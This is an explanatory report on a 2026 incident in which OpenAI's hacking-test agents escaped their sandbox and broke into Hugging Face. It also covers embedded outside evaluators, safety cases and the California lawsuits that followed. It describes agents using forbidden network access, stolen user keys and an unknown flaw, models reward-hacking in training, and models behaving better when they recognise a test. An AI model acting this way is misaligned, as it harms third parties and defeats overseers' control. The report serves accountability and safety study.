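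OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to a Chinese summary of the New York Times report (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). The employees spoke anonymously, but reporters saw the emails, and later events support the complaint. OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning, but had used it mostly on internal coding work and much less on research tests. OpenAI now estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

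Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, predicts that the story will be "Exhibit One" if anyone sues OpenAI over harm from its agents. An internal warning like this could hurt a company more in court than a system card would, because it can show that particular executives heard a specific complaint and prioritized a deadline over it.

### What acting on the warnings would have meant

The early signals look clearer to anyone who knows about the attack than they were at the time. OpenAI runs enormous numbers of agents, and many of them do odd things that come to nothing. Its response should be judged by what a careful company would have done on each date with what it knew then. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*,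 goes further than OpenAI did, since an earlier response might still have been too weak to prevent the breach.

In December 2025, acting on the warning would have meant building test environments with no usable route out. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need the service they escaped through, because the software they needed could have been placed in read-only storage. He added that high-security tests often use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. These measures would have slowed research, and some training tasks need web pages. OpenAI had no example yet of its models attacking another company, so calling it careless for leaving some connections open that winter would be harsh. OpenAI had less excuse for its weak monitoring, because it had just told the public that monitoring was one of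 its precautions.

By late May, someone at OpenAI needed to tell the security team and find out how the agents had reached the internet. The company had forbidden that access, so a barrier had failed, whatever the agents wanted it for. This was a clearer warning sign than a note asking for a missing file, which could easily seem harmless. Reporting it would have taken very little time and would not have required anyone to imagine an attack on Hugging Face.

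Even without hindsight, letting the test continue on 27 June looks like a mistake. The staff knew that the agents were meant to hack, had many of their safeguards turned off and had found a way through the network. In the staff's defence, OpenAI had concluded only a day earlier that its new models could not complete attacks on hardened targets, and anyone who believed that might have expected nothing worse than a noisy test. But stopping the run would have meant only a short delay and some lost computing time.

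OpenAI's decision to resume the tests on 7 July is the hardest to defend. It had acted fast two days earlier and promptly told JFrog about the flaw. But by 7 July it knew that agents had used a previously unknown flaw to take over one of its services. It fixed the flaw and restarted the tests. That is reasonable for an ordinary software fault, but it doesn't work when the agents being tested are good at finding new flaws, and OpenAI was running the tests because it thought they might be.

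OpenAI would have done better to keep the hacking tests off until agents could no longer get out through the package service. This was feasible, since OpenAI cut off outgoing network access for these workloads and blocked them from the service in a single day, 20 July. Doing the same on 7 July would have delayed some tests in the week it published the final GPT-5.6 system card. That delay would have had a real commercial cost, but a small one compared with the risk of a hacking model escaping.

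### Whether Hugging Face could have protected itself

If Hugging Face's security team had read everything OpenAI published before July, they would have learned that AI systems were getting much better at hacking and sometimes used credentials without permission. They could have searched their site for login keys that users had exposed, strengthened the servers that process uploaded data and improved their ability to spot intruders.

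Hugging Face had good reason to do all this anyway, since it owes its users reasonable security whether an attacker is a person or a machine. Some of the weaknesses were its own. Agents found 14 working user keys in a public dataset on its site and exploited flaws in its systems. In other respects it was well prepared, and it used its own AI tools to detect and contain the intrusion days before OpenAI knew what had happened.

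Hugging Face could not have learned what it most needed to know from anything published. OpenAI had not announced that it was running hacking agents with many safeguards turned off, that they had already escaped their limits in May, or that they had taken over an internal service in June. Hugging Face also had no particular reason to think that agents in someone else's test would search its servers for answers. If anything, the GPT-5.6 system card gave a company with hardened systems some reason to worry less.

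A private warning would have been more useful. JFrog could start work on a patch because OpenAI told it which flaw to fix. To warn Hugging Face as specifically, OpenAI would have had to investigate the May incidents closely enough to see where the agents had gone. If it had learned that, stopping the tests would have been better than sending a warning.

A warning is more useful to people who have chosen to use a product than to people who haven't. OpenAI wrote in the preview system card that people who use GPT-5.6 as a coding agent should supervise its work. Customers who read this can watch the agent, limit its access or use something else, and they bear some responsibility for the results if they ignore the advice. Hugging Face had no such choice about the test. Neither did the people whose private datasets agents copied, many of whom had probably never heard of ExploitGym.

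OpenAI remains responsible for an attack by models under its control, even if, as a defender could argue, bystanders always depend partly on their own precautions and criminals will soon have similar models however careful OpenAI is. Those arguments are a good reason for OpenAI to publish what its models can do.

Bystanders also need the means to act on a warning. In December, OpenAI had promised to give qualified defenders special access to its models' cyber abilities. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, safety filters on commercial models blocked it from analysing the intruder's code, according to ThreatCluster. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its access programme only after the attack.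 Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI. Such access would help with the next attack but could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their test.

A public warning can therefore satisfy only a small part of a developer's duty to bystanders. It lets them improve their defences in general, and it may be all a company can offer against a danger it doesn't control. But OpenAI controlled this danger and could reduce it much more easily than Hugging Face could.

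### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI made its role public the day after it discovered the connection. Before the discovery, it had thought it might be a victim, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation, and Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

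OpenAI's first announcement was prompt but left some wrong impressions. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally", which was true of the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had independently found the attack on its servers. OpenAI also called the main model "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for the public.

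The technical report is much more detailed and includes several findings that reflect badly on OpenAI. The most important is that the company's training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the program and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings for such shortcuts more often as one training run went on.

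The test itself made things worse, because OpenAI had trained a model not to give up and then set it some tasks that may be impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

These findings strengthen the case that OpenAI had a duty to act, because it had helped create both the models' ability to hack and their tendency to get around obstacles. It did so unintentionally, and every leading developer has trouble with models that cheat for rewards.

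### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model five days later. It paused other model work during August, which contributed to Astra's delay. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed the models' behaviour.

Some experts thought OpenAI's own rules had required it to pause. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that the models may have crossed into the company's Critical category. A model can qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, which is close to what happened. In an August update to the system card, OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and kept the same safeguards. That rating is easier to defend because Sol played a smaller role, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the research model.

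OpenAI's repairs to its test environments include tighter limits on outgoing traffic and several independent barriers around each high-risk agent. The company is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests. The most useful change may be a new rule for alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop the test.

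OpenAI also measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that customers were in much less danger than the July attack might imply. It also means OpenAI had been testing a configuration far more likely to make such attacks than the one it sold, in an environment that could not contain it.

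OpenAI later went further than these repairs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to 杨's summary, Pusateri said the company had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. The pause and the decision not to release the model each probably cost OpenAI far more than stopping a single test on 27 June would have.

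On 9 October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had fired some of the people who had investigated the July attack, and that three former employees had published a letter answering allegations about the reasons for the firings. OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public statement. Whatever the reasons, firing investigators could make others more hesitant to report the next early warning sign.

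### Incidents at other companies

Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. Yang's summary of the New York Times report also names Google and says the companies did not know about the attacks while they were happening. OpenAI had the most incidents. In more than ten cases, its systems tried to break into organisations without being told to, and the targets included the websites of US government agencies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, blamed poor security and careless training, but thought the other companies were not much better.

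These disclosures weaken OpenAI's claim that the July attack was an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. The exact combination probably was rare, but several companies were giving capable agents difficult tasks in environments with overlooked escape routes, so an escape of some kind was much more likely than any particular one.

They also change what other developers can reasonably be expected to do. Since 21 July, every company that tests hacking agents has known that these agents may escape a test and attack an outside party. Unlike Hugging Face, these companies can act on the warning by blocking the ways out of their tests and stopping a run when an agent finds a new one.

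## Outside evaluators and the checking of published findings

In the autumn of 2026, after the July attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although OpenAI had given some of them earlier versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final version could not have caught the July incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The new agreements let evaluators see much more, but the companies still control much of what the public can learn from what they find.

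### Why a published score is hard to interpret

The developer usually chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed companies about outside testing, OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and wrote that it reported their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". The developer decides which findings are relevant unless the evaluator can also publish for itself.

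A low score may only mean the testing was weak. METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more elicitation (better tools, clearer prompts or more attempts) would have raised the scores, which a reader who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found in joint work that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. This makes good results particularly hard to interpret, because a deceptive model that notices a test of deception should do well on it, just as an honest model should. Repeating the test won't distinguish between them, so evaluators also need to see how the company trained the model and what it does when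 staff use it for real work.

### One number and what it leaves out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to. Its main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025.

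To interpret the 1.9, a reader would need to know several other things:

- What the index covers. METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks, and progress on these may not carry over to work with vaguer goals.
- How precise the estimate is. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
- How much depends on the analysts' choices. Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.
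- Whether other data agree. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.
- What caused the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is very unsure of this.
- Who did the work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews.
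- What evidence is missing from the published version, and why.

METR put the overall rate at about 2 times the historical one, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers for much of the same kind of detail, including how testers elicited a model's abilities.

METR supplied most of this information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic let METR share the conclusions themselves, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty.

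Even so, METR's access revealed a discrepancy that nobody could have found from the public documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR was right, because a difference of 0.03 is meaningless when the uncertainty is this large.

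In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic announced METR's access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that they have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

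OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, has published its terms in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

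| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's models, safety practices and handling of risk | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six staff for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control during training, tests or internal use | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
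| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, and a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It had already stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed on a further assessment.

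Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but hiring someone to help fix a product does not provide an independent check on it.

The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models is the most worrying of these terms, because it would cover a model like the one that did most of the damage in July. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model now, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it could not publish the result.

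Evaluators also need to talk to staff, who know where the problems are. If an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo Research without the company's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

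OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees, but someone who wants to tell an evaluator that managers ignored a warning may not want the company to know about the conversation in advance. At least two OpenAI employees had given executives such a warning before July.

Companies can also affect when a finding appears. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems evaluators find before they publish them. A delay is sensible for a working jailbreak, which attackers could use immediately, but harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI tested a model badly. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a similar distinction. It gives developers advance notice of security flaws that they can fix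 and that attackers could soon exploit, and treats most flaws in a model's behaviour as a separate category.

Evaluators' right to describe these limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", may be the best part of the agreements. It at least lets readers distinguish an evaluator that found nothing from one that lacked the access to look. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

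Anthropic's terms look more generous, but its right to redact was broader than its October announcement suggests. For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR started that work in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR's next reports will be a better test of whether the redaction categories are narrow.

Money and access can also make evaluators less independent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, but OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a much more commercial arrangement, in which Anthropic and Accenture each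 expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much invested has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to publish something that could end its access.

### What happens after a bad finding

Transluce's published terms do not require OpenAI to act on a finding, however serious. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. That makes the committee the obvious body to act on a serious warning. But the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit is not exercising the oversight it promised, and suspects that the nonprofit lacks the staff and access to do so.

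Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The team has similar access, but a bank examiner reports to an authority that can give the bank orders. METR can publish its opinion and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a government will act on it. Anthropic says of embedded evaluation that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility", which is right because the evaluators cannot stop a release.

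Criticism can still have an effect. After faulting part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) published an updated review in anticipation of changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. But correcting a document is easier than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if METR thought a model too dangerous to use.

An outside evaluator's finding has more force when the company has already promised a response. If the evaluator concludes that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company can't easily ignore the safeguards its own framework requires at that level. It can still dispute the conclusion, as the disagreement over Anthropic's early warning threshold shows. No agreement that Anthropic or OpenAI has described gives the evaluator the final decision.

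### Cotra's case for open evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim to check and an accepted way of checking it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may even do well on a safety benchmark because its training taught it to game the benchmark.

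Cotra wants evaluators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy a safety method and test it on their own models. They now learn about each other's methods mostly from public documents, which usually lack the detail needed to do this. Scientists outside the industry could also help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain than company staff from moving fast. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

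Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came close to this ideal, and told careful readers that their interpretation was "about as good as mine". The same was not true of METR's November report on Anthropic, because readers could not see most of the important evidence.

Anthropic has serious reasons for withholding some information. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors, such as the details of an exploit, and that some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic told METR that the November redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information is partly self-interested, but there is also a safety argument for it, since publishing ways to speed up AI would make things worse if AI is advancing dangerously fast.

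This conflicts directly with Cotra's hope that companies will learn from each other, though more sharply for some kinds of evidence than for others. A description of how a company detects a disobedient agent would help rivals make their agents safer, while an account of how its models speed up research might mostly help rivals go faster. Companies therefore have a much weaker excuse for secrecy about their safeguards than about their training methods. At present, the company that would be embarrassed by a disclosure also decides whether it is too dangerous to publish. An outside referee could decide the difficult cases instead.

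Disclosure indices measure only how much companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of one such index, scores the company on individual questions. OpenAI got 0 for not naming the largest public datasets it used in training, and 1 for explaining which web crawler it uses and how site owners can block it. These scores let people compare companies and notice when they become more secretive. But a company could answer every question about its crawler and still publish too little for anyone to judge whether its models are dangerous.

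### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can report test results in a system card and leave readers to interpret them, but in a safety case the developer must state a conclusion, explain how each piece of evidence supports it, and address the ways it could be wrong. If the developer can't make that argument, the system has not passed, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

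OpenAI has begun writing safety cases for its training and internal use of models, and says its new assessments will complement them. Apollo Research will test four claims that could form part of a safety case: that training did not encourage a model to subvert its developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the model has not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

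The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. A clean record in internal use is reassuring only if OpenAI would have noticed attempted misconduct. A reviewer who finds a serious gap in detection therefore weakens the third claim too, even without finding any misconduct. A system card might present the same two facts in different chapters without connecting them.

This is a good reason to require safety cases, especially since ordinary test results can look too good when a model recognises that it is being tested. Cotra's doubts apply here too. If nobody knows how to measure a model's tendency to subvert control, a developer can write a tidy argument from poor evidence, and its conclusion may sound more certain than a plain list of results would. Someone must also decide how much risk counts as "safe enough", and under these agreements the developer still makes that decision.

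OpenAI could answer part of this objection by publishing the claims and reasoning in its safety case, even where it has to withhold some of the data, and marking each step that depends on evidence readers can't see. Transluce will see some of the safety case documents, but most scientists who could find a weak step in the argument will not.

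## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had told the public for years that AI would be able to carry out cyberattacks, and Bonta argues that it can therefore hardly claim to have been surprised when its own models did so. A nonprofit law group had sued over the same attack seven weeks earlier.

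### What the state alleges

Bonta filed the 31-page complaint in San Francisco Superior Court, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which builds the models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the two legal claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and, despite its name, protects the public as well as competitors. A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, as when a factory's fumes drift over a town.

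The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models could find new flaws in computer networks and attack them without help. It also knew that they behaved unpredictably and might deceive people or cause damage to finish a task. OpenAI put safeguards on the models it released but deliberately removed them for its experiments. The California Attorney General concludes that OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment", which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. This is partly a legal point, since an attack by a rogue machine sounds like an accident nobody could have prevented.

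Bonta alleges that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade". He may be referring to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which OpenAI staff helped write and which predicted automated hacking. But the early warnings were mostly about criminals using AI and had little to do with a developer losing control of its own test. The system card for GPT-5.6, which described a model copying login credentials without permission, is much closer to what happened. A recent document like that probably helps the state's case more than the years of earlier warnings.

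Alongside these warnings, the complaint cites reassurances from OpenAI, which allegedly told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. Bonta calls these statements misleading and accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), those policies include the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous, robust monitoring that OpenAI allegedly lacked.

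The state also presents the July incident as part of a pattern. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The agents' other targets included a foreign government's health databases.

Bonta wants court orders that would stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The count can be far higher in deception cases. In 2022, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The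 penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the company had sent out a huge number of misleading communications. Even so, a court order governing how OpenAI runs its tests is probably a greater threat to the company than the penalties.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

So far OpenAI has defended itself mainly in the press. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian and BBC reports, found no ruling or court response by 17 November. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's answer was not due before mid-December. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags".

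*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who lists the company's steps since the attack: a detailed technical report, an independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. These steps are real, and some were costly. They could help persuade a judge that no order is necessary, but they came too late to show that OpenAI was careful in July.

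The company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also objects that the state seems to be singling out his company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models. If careful companies have the same accidents, an accident alone does not prove carelessness. But a court can find a whole industry careless, as one did in the 1932 case of the tugboat without a radio. The other companies also made their disclosures after July, so those disclosures are little evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen.

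Pusateri says that most of the incidents OpenAI has found were of low severity and had limited or no impact. This is a fair response to the figure of 80, which means little without a definition of "loss of control". An agent that fetched one forbidden file and a swarm that took over another company's servers might each count as one incident. OpenAI could show how severe the incidents were by publishing the list of them.

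That is also roughly what Bonta says he asked for. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. Both could be partly right, since the company published a great deal about the Hugging Face attack but much less about the other incidents, and an investigator can't judge from a thorough account of one incident whether the others were harmless.

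Other attorneys general had demanded answers before Bonta sued. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition contends that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. That is wrong, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. The mistake would matter in court, because laws on defective products mostly cover products that a company puts on the market, and this attack came from inside a test. Laws on unfair competition and public nuisance fit the facts better, because both can cover what a company does on its own premises.

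### The nonprofit's suit and the autonomy rule

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was taking no action. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail.

| | California Attorney General | LASST |
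|---|---|---|
| Main claims | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Unfair competition, based partly on the state's computer crime law |
| Injury to the plaintiff | Not required | Lost money or property |
| Remedies | Court orders, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits | Court orders and legal fees, but no damages |
| OpenAI's response | The suit singles it out | "Completely without merit" |

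The computer crime law forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. It lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but LASST owned none of the servers. The group therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over practices that other laws forbid. To sue under that law, LASST must itself have lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack.

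This claim has some basis in California law. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court held in California Medical Association v. Aetna that an organisation can sue if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending is separate from preparing the lawsuit. Since LASST exists largely to bring lawsuits, OpenAI will probably argue that the briefings were preparation for this one. Bonta doesn't have to show this kind of spending, because the law lets him sue on the public's behalf.

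LASST also invokes section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. Under the section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". OpenAI therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the agents acted on their own.

The rule still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer might try to bring back the forbidden argument as one about foreseeability, by saying that no reasonable person could have expected the model's behavior. Published warnings matter most here, because a company that has told customers its models go beyond their instructions will find it hard to tell a court that it never expected one to do so.

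The rule also doesn't prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the computer crime law requires. LASST quotes from METR's report on the attack, in which METR found that some agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Courts often treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, but no court does this with a model's reasoning. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's own people caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately not checking it.

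The claim about what OpenAI knew looks like the weakest part of the case. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises LASST's position that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. OpenAI did know in early July that agents had escaped a test and taken over one of its internal services, but it says it learned only on 20 July that they were inside Hugging Face.

LASST's better argument, which does not depend on the computer crime law, is that OpenAI's habit of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is itself an unfair practice. It alludes to a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. A company whose experiments make the internet more dangerous should not respond by telling everyone else to improve their security. Bonta makes nearly the same point when he writes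 that governments, businesses and the public should not bear the cost of protecting themselves from "unsafe experiments".

Both suits use OpenAI's publications as evidence. Much of LASST's account comes from the company's technical report of 26 August. General counsels at other companies might therefore advise publishing less. But Bonta subpoenaed material that OpenAI had not published, so publishing less would have protected the company only temporarily.

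### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

Neither suit over the Hugging Face attack includes an ordinary negligence claim, but an injured company could still bring one. California's general rule is broad. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the autonomy bill, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property.

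What counts as ordinary care depends on the danger. Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided the tugboat case, set out a well-known test in 1947, in a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that loss.

The following figures are invented. A developer wants to test a hacking agent and could spend $5 million on an isolated site that the agent could not escape. If the developer tests the agent on its ordinary network instead and the agent gets out, other companies will lose $200 million.

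| Chance of escape on the ordinary network | Expected loss | Is the $5 million site worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | No |
| 2.5% | $5 million | It breaks even |
| 10% | $20 million | Yes |

On Monday the developer has good reason to put the risk at 1%, and it decides not to build the site. On Tuesday the agent breaks out of a small practice environment and the engineers raise their estimate to 10%, but the developer still doesn't build the site. Building it costs the same on both days, but by Tuesday the failure to build is careless because the estimated risk is higher. A test result can therefore create liability for inaction that was reasonable before the test.

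The law judges a developer by what a reasonable company would have known, even if the developer never ran the test. The same arithmetic can show when a reasonable company would have run it. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the practice run would give the alarming result. If it did, the developer would spend $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million, a net gain of $15 million. A 5% chance of that gain is worth $750,000, so any test that costs less than that is worth running.

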